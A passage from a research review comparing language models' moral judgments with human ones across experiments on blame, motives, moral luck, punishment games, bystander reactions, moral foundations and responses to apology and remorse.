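The researchers used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's strength, from 1 to 10, is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. The box goes up if their combined force is at least equal to its weight. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all these numbers and the result of the lift, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved. They then compared the ratings with those people had given in an earlier study using the same 55 combinations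 of numbers.

They then asked which simple rule best reproduced each set of answers. One rule was based only on force, another on effort, and a third on whether more effort (or less, after a success) would have changed the result. An average of the last two rules best matched people's judgments of responsibility.

In this invented case, the force rule and the human rule give different answers. The box weighs 8. Ana uses 75% of her strength of 4, and Ben uses 30% of his strength of 10, so each exerts a force of 3. Their combined force is 6, so the box stays on the floor.

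1. **Force.** Blame is proportional to how far a contestant's force falls short of the maximum, 10. Ana and Ben both fall short by 7, so they get equal blame.
2. **Effort.** Blame is proportional to unused effort. Ana held back 25% and Ben held back 70%.
3. **Possible effort.** Ana couldn't have saved the lift, because even her full strength of 4 plus Ben's 3 makes only 7. Ben could have saved it by using half of his strength. The rule imagines him picking a higher effort at random, from 31% to 100% in steps of one point. The box goes up for 51 of those 70 values, or 73%.
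4. **Whose fault was it?** Each contestant's score is the average of two chances: that they could have changed the result, and that their partner could not have. Ana's is (0 + 0.27) ÷ 2, or 0.14. Ben's is (0.73 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.86.
5. **The human rule.** Averaging these scores with unused effort gives 0.19 for Ana and 0.78 for Ben.

| | Strength | Effort | Force | Blame by force (0–10) | Blame by effort and possible effort (0–10) |
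|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 75% | 3 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Ben | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

(The rules predict how blame varies between contestants, not the exact ratings.)

The force rule best fitted the judgments of all three models. When two contestants exerted the same force, people put more blame on the strong one who held back, as the last column predicts, while the models blamed both about equally. When two contestants made the same effort, people blamed them about equally, while the models put more blame on the weaker one.

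When the lift succeeded, the models' ratings correlated with people's at .79 to .90. When it failed, the correlations were .46 for GPT-4, .20 for GPT-4o and −.11 for GPT-4o-mini. An overall comparison of credit would have missed most of the disagreement between models and people. In a second experiment, the models assigned bonuses instead of blame and credit. People rewarded effort almost exclusively, while the models again based their decisions on force.

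A follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?*, extended the blame and credit experiment to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The force rule best explained the judgments of seven, including all four of Meta's Llama models. Two small or older models fitted none of the rules, and Alibaba's larger Qwen model fitted the force and human rules equally well. Larger models generally judged failures more like people did, but most still fitted the force rule better than the human one. All ten models are now old, and they answered with a number straight away. A current model that reasons before it answers could easily work out that Ana's best effort would have made no difference, but it is unknown whether it would then blame her less.

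Xiang and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may value effort because it shows a willingness to contribute, while the text that models learn from may emphasize results more. Models may also be bad at working out what would have happened otherwise, or may work it out but not treat it as relevant to blame. The researchers didn't test these explanations against each other. Also, no one in the game does anything wrong or hurts anyone by underperforming at box-lifting, and people may allow for inability differently when there is a victim.

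### The motives of a whistleblower

Wu and Dreher studied how models judge the motives behind a deliberate act, using newer models than most earlier experiments did. In their story, set in a hospital, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments he or she didn't provide. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells an outside regulator, or goes to a national newspaper.

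The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study. One had 125 people recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and the other had 742 members of an online panel. Each person read one version and rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four kinds of motive: duty, a wish to help, self-interest and hostility. The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each model rated each of the four versions 200 times, then did the same with instructions matched to the second human sample.

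On character, the models mostly agreed with people. They generally rated Dr Bauer higher for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet, and highest for reporting it to the hospital or the regulator. In the comparison with the smaller sample, their average ratings correlated with people's at .90 or more. However, each correlation was based on only four averages, and at least one was high despite a large error. Llama's was .92, even though it gave almost the same character rating for silence (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

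The results for motives were different. The table shows how much each rating changed, on a scale from 1 to 6, when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the sample of 125.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
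| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was acting out of duty. They thought this doctor was no more eager to help anyone than one who kept quiet, and somewhat more likely to want to harm a colleague. Every model rated the doctor who reported as more eager to help, and three of the five also rated that doctor as slightly less hostile. Averaged over the whole study, the models gave higher ratings than people did for the wish to help (by 1.13 points) and duty (0.70), and lower ratings for hostility (1.07) and self-interest (0.91).

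A model that assumes good motives could be lenient even if its moral standards were as strict as anyone's. Suppose a man tells his friend's wife that her husband is having an affair. Many people would excuse him if he did it to spare her further deception, but blame him if he did it to ruin his friend. A judge who assumes the kinder motive will therefore blame him less. This leniency should be greatest when the story leaves the motive open, as most real complaints and quarrels do.

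Perceived hostility also seemed to matter less in the models' ratings of character. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives held equal. For most of the models, the change was between a drop of 0.07 and a rise of 0.01. A model might therefore be lenient even towards someone who is obviously spiteful. This result is less certain than the difference in the ratings themselves, because many of the models' answers were bunched near the top of the scale, which can distort the relationship between two ratings.

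It is uncertain how much leniency would follow, but in this story it would probably be very little. Using the human figures, 1.07 points less hostility would improve Dr Bauer's character rating by only about 0.15 points. More importantly, the study mainly concerns a whistleblower, who most people think did the right thing. Nobody rated the motives of Dr Schmitt, who committed the fraud. The models may be just as charitable towards wrongdoers, or they may associate whistleblowing with heroism. Three of them also distinguished much more sharply than people did between the doctor who reported the fraud and the one who kept quiet, which doesn't look like general leniency. The study used one scenario, and Wu and Dreher didn't register their analysis in advance.

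### Accidents, failed attempts and negligence

No published study appears to have tested current models on all four combinations of intention and outcome from the story of Grace and the white powder. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether these models forgive accidents more readily than people do, or condemn failed attempts more severely. The closest experiments change only the outcome or only who caused the harm, and nearly all of them used models from 2023.

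Almeida and colleagues included two experiments in which someone takes a risk that ends either harmlessly or badly. In the first, people estimated the chance of a bad outcome, learned what happened, and then judged the risk again, along with recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. People who learned of a bad outcome rated it as having been more likely, even though the outcome should make no difference to how likely it was beforehand. They also gave higher ratings for negligence, blame and punishment.

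GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 did the same to a much greater degree. The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest effect among people was 0.83. Among these three models, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. (Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers and showed no reliable effect on blame.)

Part of the difference between the models' effect sizes and people's comes from how *d* is calculated. It divides a difference in points by how far answers typically lie from their average, so less varied answers give a larger *d*. The models' answers varied about half as much as people's, so the same difference in points would give them a *d* nearly twice as large, or about 1.5 at most. Many of the models' effects were well above that, so the models probably did react more strongly to the outcome. But *d*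 measures only the gap between judgements of lucky and unlucky people, so a large value could mean that the models were harsh on the unlucky, generous to the lucky, or both.

In the second experiment, each participant judged both outcomes. This mostly removed the outcome's effect on people's judgments, except on blame and punishment. GPT-4 showed the same pattern more strongly. It put the risk at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 usable answers, but still assigned more blame and punishment when the outcome was bad. Claude 2.1 became more consistent on negligence and recklessness, but the outcome had a larger effect on its blame ratings. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the outcome on almost every measure. So showing both outcomes together didn't reliably reduce the effect of luck on the models' judgments.

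*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared blame for human drivers with blame for driverless cars, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the second half of 2023. In one crash, the driver of a partly automated car causes an accident that kills someone. In another, a driver who has done nothing obviously wrong swerves to avoid a vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. In other versions, an automated system is in charge. The researchers wrote the second story themselves, so it can't have been in the models' training data. The human ratings came from 325 people in China for the first crash and 259 for the second.

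| Crash | Driver | Blame: people | Blame: GPT-4 | Cause: people | Cause: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver causes the accident | Human | 7.42 | 8.30 | 7.22 | 9.32 |
| | Machine | 7.92 | 9.01 | 7.90 | 9.73 |
| Driver swerves to avoid another car | Human | 5.24 | 3.80 | 6.08 | 6.45 |
| | Machine | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.82 | 7.89 |

(Ratings run from 1 to 10. Those for the machine cover the automated system and its manufacturer together.)

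GPT-4 blamed the human driver who caused the first crash 0.9 points more than people did, and the driver who swerved 1.4 points less. Yet its rating of how far the driver who swerved caused the death was slightly higher than people's, so it seems to have separated causing harm from being at fault more sharply than they did. GPT-3.5 blamed the driver who swerved about as much as people did (5.35).

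Together with the experiments on risk, this suggests that GPT-4 may have judged careless people who caused harm severely and careful ones leniently. The evidence is thin, because the two crashes differ in more than the driver's fault and different people judged them. In the second study, the models also answered in English, while the participants were Chinese. A proper test would change only the driver's carefulness.

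People and GPT-4 both blamed machines more than human drivers for the same crash. In the swerving story, the difference was 1.5 points for people and 2.9 for GPT-4. They gave the machine almost the same blame, so the extra difference came from GPT-4 blaming the human driver less than people did.

The models' ratings of machines didn't always match people's, however. Chu and colleagues also used four American stories in which bad luck, such as a falling tree, leads to a crash. The Americans in the original study had judged a driverless car's action to be more intentional than a human driver's, and the car to be more responsible. The models mostly rated the car's action as less intentional, and often rated the car as less responsible too. Their explanations were that a car follows its programming and has no intentions, and that its developers share the responsibility. The result for responsibility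 therefore differed from the result for blame, perhaps because the first crash study had combined the car with its manufacturer and this one hadn't.

Lawyers often teach a cost-benefit test for negligence, under which someone is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Ordinary people pay more attention to what others normally do. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated an experiment on this with language models and found that they also put social norms first. He ran each judgment in a new session so that a model couldn't make its answer consistent with an earlier one. This and two other experiments, on consent and contracts, produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, since they exaggerated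 some effects and understated others.

In human judgments, the effect of the outcome depends on the intention and on the question asked. A model could respond to both intention and outcome in the right direction and still combine them wrongly, so knowing its response to each is not enough to predict how much it will blame someone for an accident. Wu and Dreher cite a large replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions between factors, and often exaggerated the effects they did reproduce.

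Several newer studies examine related factors, but none combines different intentions with different outcomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied anger while models rated blame and punishment in legal cases. When the researchers steered Alibaba's Qwen3 towards anger, it chose harsher punishments, as angry people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* varied other circumstances that are known to change people's moral judgments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examined judgments of how responsible patients are for illnesses that their own drinking or smoking may have helped to cause, which is closer to carelessness than to an accident. Failed attempts are the least explored, since the experiments on risky conduct and car crashes don't include anyone who tried to cause harm and failed.

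## Experiments on punishment and social sanctions

Most of the experiments on intention and causation asked models for ratings, and a harsh rating has no consequences for anyone. Other experiments let models decide whether to punish someone, or asked them how bystanders would react to a wrong. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that models are harsher than people.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

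Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used an economic game that measures how much an onlooker will give up to punish unfairness between two strangers. Each round has three steps:

1. Players 1 and 2 earn 30 points together. Player 1 decides how to divide them and keeps between 15 and 20. Player 2 has no say.
2. Player 3, the onlooker, receives 10 points and sees the split.
3. Player 3 either accepts the split or pays a fee of 0 to 9 points to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2's earnings stay the same either way.

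In the study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played as Player 3 for 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten fees. The other two players were simulated. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini played the same rounds. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Each model was run once for every participant, with a persona based on that person's age, gender and personality scores.

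People punished Player 1 in 35% of rounds, compared with 68% for o3-mini, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, 82% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86% for GPT-3.5. The table shows each one's punishment rate in five kinds of round, calculated from the regression coefficients that Liu and colleagues published.

| Split (Player 1 : Player 2) | Fee | People | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
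| 15:15 | 0 | 20% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 42% |
| 16:14 | 0 | 39% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 70% |
| 16:14 | 9 | 9% | 35% | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| 20:10 | 0 | 84% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 20:10 | 9 | 32% | 82% | 90% | 100% | 99% |

When punishment was free, the three newer models almost always punished a Player 1 who kept one point too many. Most people did not, though they punished more often as the split became more unequal. The newer models were also more lenient than people towards a Player 1 who split the points evenly. One person in five took everything from that player when it cost nothing, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never did. These models therefore distinguished more sharply than people did between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, much as the models in Grizzard's study rated bad acts worse and good acts better than people did.

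GPT-3.5, by contrast, punished many even splits, and it punished more often when the fee was higher. Its high rate of punishment is therefore weak evidence that it is strict about fairness.

Liu and colleagues also express the differences as odds ratios. The odds of punishment are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 35% means odds of 0.54. For an average split and fee, the odds were 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The article's main text gives a ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but its own coefficient implies about 90 million. A regression can't estimate a sensible ratio for DeepSeek-V3 because the model punished practically every uneven split and no even ones, so the percentages are a better guide to the size of the difference.

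The fee also affected the models less than it affected people. For uneven splits, raising it by about three points lowered the punishment rate by 16 percentage points among people, 11 for o3-mini, 4 for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 1 for DeepSeek-V3. But o3-mini did punish less often when the offence was slight and the fee was high, as the third row of the table shows.

The models had nothing to lose, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the difference at 16:14 was just as striking when punishment was free. People also had little to lose, since ten points were worth about a tenth of a yuan.

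The instructions may have contributed to the sudden jump at 16:14. They told the models that an even split "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other splits were "not absolutely fair". People received similar instructions, but a model that took them literally would treat one extra point as a violation. The personas don't explain the high punishment rates, because the models punished in 75% to 85% of rounds without them.

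Before deciding, players also had to rate how positive or negative their emotions were, and how intense. Liu and colleagues left this question out of a second experiment and found that answering it roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. The effect was about the same for o3-mini and larger for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models, so some of the gap in the main experiment comes from asking about emotions. Other studies also find that emotional content affects models' judgments, including experiments that induce anger inside a model. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of moral situations. Models rated the conduct as less acceptable when the emotions were negative and more acceptable when they were positive, sometimes by enough to reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

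A more basic limitation is that Player 3 could only accept the split or take everything. At 16:14, punishment takes all 16 points from Player 1 for keeping one more than an equal share. Many people may have disapproved of the split but thought the penalty excessive. The game can't show whether the models would have chosen a smaller fine if they could, so it is better evidence of a low threshold for punishment than of a preference for heavy penalties.

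*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. The models' decisions to punish depended on both the unfairness of the split and the fee, so models don't always ignore the fee. However, the two studies share some authors, and all the models they tested are now old.

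A different game suggests that frequent punishment doesn't always serve fairness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot, and in one version they can also punish each other. Among people, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, because it deters players from profiting from the pot without contributing. Among the models, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

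The models punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to those who contributed more. Some people do this too, usually to retaliate against cooperators who punished them earlier. But the models did it from the first round, before anyone had punished them. The models in Liu's study may have seemed to enforce fairness strictly partly because they could punish only the person who divided the points.

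### Predicting how bystanders will react

A model can also expect harsh reactions from other people. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied such expectations in *Beyond Right and Wrong* using NormReact, a dataset they built from 450 everyday violations described on Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear. Each violation has a male and a female version. The researchers asked 871 people how the wrongdoer and any observers would feel, and what the observers would do. The observers could be close friends and relatives, more distant acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers.

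For each kind of observer, participants chose from eight reactions: doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally, confronting the person physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising, and celebrating. They said what observers *would* and *should* do. Six models answered the same questions without personas. Three were leading commercial models at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), and three smaller open models (gpt-oss-20b, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B).

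People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. They chose "do nothing" 22% of the time for close friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% for close friends and relatives to 12.5% for acquaintances and 8% for strangers. Scolding a stranger for a minor lapse may itself break a norm.

The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, and too little inaction. The open models were furthest from people's answers on gossip, which they overpredicted by up to 66% among acquaintances. The commercial models and gpt-oss did shift towards "do nothing" for strangers, but overall the models' predictions got worse as the relationship became more distant and inaction became people's usual answer.

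When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation. People preferred restraint in both cases. They thought observers would gossip but mostly didn't think observers should. The "should" answers come closest to advice, so someone who asks a chatbot how to deal with a coworker who takes credit for other people's work may get a more confrontational answer than most people would give.

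GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the violations about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong. Only the open models rated them more wrong. For at least three of the six models, then, the extra sanctions must come from beliefs about how people react, or ought to react, and not from a harsher judgment of the act.

Part of the difference may come from how strongly the models link disapproval to action. People expected sanctions to become gradually more likely as observers' emotions grew stronger. Several models predicted near-certain sanctions even when emotions were only moderately strong, and ratings of wrongness showed a similar pattern. This resembles the jump at 16:14 in the punishment game, where a slight offence triggered the full response.

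The models also predicted a narrower range of emotions in observers. Open models predicted too much anger and disgust, and commercial ones too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people expected a wrongdoer's close friends and relatives to feel, but between 4% and 11% of those the models chose. These feelings might lead friends and relatives to apologise on the wrongdoer's behalf or help repair the harm.

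But a single label such as "punitive" hides differences between models. Claude tended to miss disapproval from strangers that people expected, while Llama tended to predict disapproval that people did not expect. Of the reactions Claude predicted, 80% were correct, but it found only 73% of those that people expected. Llama found 96% of them, but only 69% of its predictions were correct.

The human baseline in this study also consists of predictions, since nobody observed real bystanders. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If their participants did so, real bystanders are even more passive than participants predicted, and the models are further from real behaviour than from the survey answers. Each participant rated only three scenarios, and agreement between participants was moderate, so the averages are more reliable than the answer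 for any one scenario. The study also tested the models with only one wording of the questions.

Models do take relationships and the seriousness of an offence into account in other settings. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models about reporting crimes such as fraud and burglary in three ways: what is morally right, what people would do, and what the model itself would decide. On all three questions, models favoured reporting more often for serious crimes and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. The models in NormReact therefore probably take social distance into account, but seem to misjudge how much it matters for minor wrongs, which people mostly let pass.

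### Which wrongs models take more seriously

Average ratings of wrongness can hide differences between kinds of wrong. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, looked for these using moral foundations theory. This theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, sorts moral intuitions into six kinds: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. (Sanctity covers reactions to conduct that people find degrading or impure, even if nobody is hurt.)

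Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short vignettes and asked how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). He compared their answers with those of a nationally representative American sample from a 2015 study. The table gives one example of each kind of wrong. The human ratings for these examples, on a five-point scale, come from *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which uses the same style of vignette. The last column gives Kirgis's result for each kind as a whole.

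| Kind of wrong | Example | Human rating of the example | Models' ratings of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A boy sets traps for stray cats | 3.6 | More severe than people's |
| Unfairness | A professor marks a student down out of dislike | 3.7 | More severe |
| Restricting liberty | A man won't let his wife leave home | 3.3 | More severe |
| Disloyalty | A US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are | 2.8 | Less severe |
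| Defying authority | A woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps | 3.3 | Less severe |
| Impurity | A drunk old man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar | 3.4 | Less severe |

The models differed most from people on disloyalty, which OpenAI's models treated especially lightly. Models still ranked the six kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did, so they differed mostly in how much weight they gave each kind. Like the models, Americans on the political left tend to put more weight on care and fairness relative to the other foundations, and Kirgis describes the models' pattern as a liberal slant.

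The vignettes also included harmless oddities, such as someone who insists on using an old rotary phone. Most models rated these at about zero, below the human average. Only the models from Meta and xAI were at least as severe as people. Most models therefore had a higher threshold for condemnation here than people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models object to every departure from a norm.

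For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than smaller ones. The larger models judged harm, unfairness and restrictions of liberty more severely, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely. Kirgis tested no models newer than mid-2025, but if the trend has continued, current models will differ from people more than the ones he tested.

Kirgis suggests that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies encourage in training. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model trained to favour candour might rate this as only slightly wrong. This explanation is untested, and the study can't show which stage of training produced the differences. The study also relies on a single human sample more than ten years old, so some of the gap could reflect changes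 in American opinion since then.

These results may help explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini matched people's average ratings of wrongness in NormReact. Rai and colleagues drew about equal numbers of violations from five moral foundations, and three of the five traditional foundations are loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model that was too severe about cruelty and cheating could have been too mild about the rest, so that its errors cancelled out in the average. By the same logic, a test mostly about cruelty and cheating will make models look harsher than one that includes disloyal employees and disobedient children.

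A model's severity therefore depends on both the kind of wrong and the task. The same model can rate an act as people do, predict more sanctions than people do, and choose a penalty that few people would choose. Models can also be more lenient than people, as when they refuse to deny patients a transplant for being responsible for their own illness. So a harsh rating is weak evidence that a model would impose a harsh penalty, and a prediction that others will be angry is even weaker evidence.

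## Experiments on apology and remorse

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the wrongdoer says nothing afterwards. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people respond to apologies, but the experiments with language models are recent and few. People don't always judge a wrongdoer more leniently after an apology, so there is no simple human standard to compare the models with.

### When an apology helps

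Robbennolt (2024) reviews the human research in *Apologies, Remorse, and Amends*. People who receive a good apology tend to be less angry, think better of the wrongdoer, expect less trouble in future and choose milder punishments. Vague, conditional or blame-shifting apologies ("I'm sorry that you are having a problem") have weaker effects, and a bad enough apology can make matters worse.

In one of her own early experiments, people imagined that a neighbour on a bicycle had knocked them down and broken their arm. The cyclist had been riding fast while reaching for a water bottle, and offered to cover their costs. Some people read that the cyclist didn't apologise. Others read a partial apology, in which the cyclist was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. A third group read a full apology, in which the cyclist also took full blame for the accident. About 20 people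 read each version.

| | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the offer | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Would reject it | 43% | 25% | 13–14% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | 13–14% |
| The cyclist feels regret (1–5) | 2.86 | 2.63 | 4.14 |
| The cyclist is a moral person (1–5) | 2.65 | 2.70 | 3.86 |
| The cyclist behaved badly (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.10 |
| The cyclist will take care in future (1–5) | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.18 |

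People's ratings after the partial apology were about the same as after no apology, and its effect was mostly to make them unsure what to do about the offer. The full apology improved every rating in the table, including the rating of the cyclist's conduct, although the cyclist had ridden the same way in each version. But it didn't change how responsible people thought the cyclist was for the accident, which they rated at about 4.5 out of 5 in all three versions. They already knew the cyclist was at fault, so they learned something new from the admission only about the cyclist's character.

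When fault is in dispute, an admission is also evidence. Robbennolt reports that injured people who receive an apology tend to lower their settlement demands, while lawyers who read an apology addressed to their client tend to raise theirs. She suggests that lawyers pay particular attention to apologies as admissions. In a criminal case, the same remorseful words can therefore help convict a defendant and later help reduce the sentence. An experiment on remorse has to make clear whether the judges are deciding on guilt or on a sentence.

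### How people read remorse

Remorse doesn't always help after a conviction either. In *Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions*, Corwin, Cramer and colleagues (2012) showed students a five-minute video of an actor playing a man convicted of murdering a shop attendant during a robbery. The students chose between the death penalty and life in prison without parole. In some versions the man apologised for the death and the pain he had caused. In others he apologised only to his own family and regretted the opportunities he had missed. While the judge spoke, he either cried and hung his head, or looked bored, smiled and passed notes to his lawyer.

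The man seemed more remorseful when he cried (an average of 4.00 out of 5) than when he looked bored (3.34), but his words had no clear effect on how remorseful he seemed. Of the students who heard the remorseful words, 75% chose life in prison rather than death, compared with 80% of those who heard the self-centred words. Students chose death more often when his words and behaviour were both remorseful or both unremorseful than when they didn't match.

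Corwin and colleagues offer two explanations for the harsher treatment of the man who seemed remorseful in every way. The students may have thought he was acting, or they may have believed him and considered the murder too serious for remorse to matter. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. The participants were 184 students whose decisions had no consequences, so the odd sentencing pattern needs confirmation. The effect of demeanour matters more than that pattern for comparisons with language models, because a model that reads a transcript has only the man's words, which barely affected how remorseful he seemed to the students.

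Professional judges also find remorse hard to recognise. For *So You're Sorry?*, Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 criminal judges about remorse. In *Judging Remorse*, Zhong reports that judges generally accepted remorse as a valid legal idea but disagreed about how to recognise it, for which crimes it matters most and at what stage of a case.

In a 2026 review, the criminologist Colleen Berryessa describes *remorse bias*, in which judges and other officials can misread real remorse as insincere, especially when a defendant belongs to a stereotyped group or has a background very different from their own. A defendant's criminal history, type of offence, mental health, drug use and race or culture can affect how officials judge remorse, according to Rutgers University's *Evidence in Action* (2026). People also show remorse differently, partly because of differences in personality,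 mental health, culture and education (Greberman and Berryessa, 2025).

For a companion study, Berryessa and Greberman interviewed 61 American trial judges about how such assumptions can affect sentences. Interviews can show how judges think about remorse, but not how often they misjudge it, because nobody has an independent measure of what a defendant felt. So a model that agreed closely with judges about who was remorseful might share their mistakes. One such mistake would be to count a criminal record twice, first as a reason for a heavier sentence and then as a reason to disbelieve the apology.

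### JuryBench

JuryBench is the largest test of how models respond to a wrongdoer's own words. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 500 American criminal cases in which the defendant has an arguable defence, such as self-defence or duress. A practising lawyer checked the cases. Each case comes with two defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, and each defendant has a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences.

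Each of 20 models then played 12 jurors, whose profiles ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Every juror judged every defendant once with the statement and once without it. Wu reports 432,000 decisions in total, although 500 cases with 960 decisions each would make 480,000.

The jurors chose either "not guilty" or one charge from a list. The lawyer had scored each charge's severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes), with felonies above 5. Wu defines the *statement effect* as the severity of a juror's verdict without the statement minus its severity with the statement. A positive number means the statement made the juror more lenient.

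In one case, a woman is on trial because her partner died of a single stab wound during a late-night fight in her apartment. The knife has her fingerprints on it, and he seems to have sent her threatening messages. In her statement she says that she is "sorry beyond words", that he came at her with a bottle, that she feared for her child and herself, and that she only wanted to make him stop. Suppose that manslaughter has a severity of 10 and that one model's 12 jurors vote as follows (the numbers and votes are invented):

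1. Nine jurors give the same verdict with and without the statement, so the effect for each of them is 0.
2. One juror accepts that she was defending herself and changes from manslaughter to not guilty. The effect is 10 − 0 = 10.
3. Two jurors take her apology as an admission and change from not guilty to manslaughter. The effect for each is 0 − 10 = −10.
4. The average effect is (10 − 10 − 10) ÷ 12, or −0.83.

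An average of −0.83 can therefore come from a few jurors who change their verdicts completely while most don't change theirs at all. The real results look much like this, since the statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It raised average severity in 15 of the 20 models and lowered it in five. The table shows the two extremes and some models in between.

| Model | Average statement effect | More lenient verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
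|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.06 | 8% | 9% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.28 | 12% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

These effects are small on a 15-point scale, averaging −0.11 across all 20 models. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance, and Wu doesn't report how often a juror's verdict varied when the text stayed the same. This omission matters most for models such as GPT-5.5, whose harsher and more lenient changes almost balance.

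### Remorse and the rest of the statement

The statement effect doesn't measure how much credit a model gives for remorse. The woman in the stabbing case expresses remorse, but she also confirms that she struck her partner, claims self-defence and appeals to the jurors' sympathy as a mother, any of which could change a verdict.

The lawyer rated every statement separately for remorse and emotional force, each from 1 to 5. Wu added a third measure, for how well the defendant's background suited the juror. Each juror had a score from −5 (most conservative) to 5 (most liberal), and each defendant had a score on the same scale for which kind of juror was likely to sympathise. Wu multiplied the two scores, so a defendant who scored 4 would get +12 with a liberal juror who scored 3 and −12 with a conservative juror who scored −3.

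A regression then estimated how the statement effect changed with each measure, holding the other two constant. Stronger remorse went with milder verdicts in a sizable minority of models, including DeepSeek V4, Gemini and some GPT models. It went with harsher verdicts in Grok and a few other GPT models, and had no clear effect in about half of the models.

The effect of remorse can be the opposite of the average effect of hearing a defendant's statement. DeepSeek V4 Pro became harsher on average after hearing defendants, but less so when they were more remorseful. Grok became more lenient on average, but less so when defendants were more remorseful. The regression therefore suggests that DeepSeek credits remorse and Grok doesn't, the reverse of what the first table alone would suggest.

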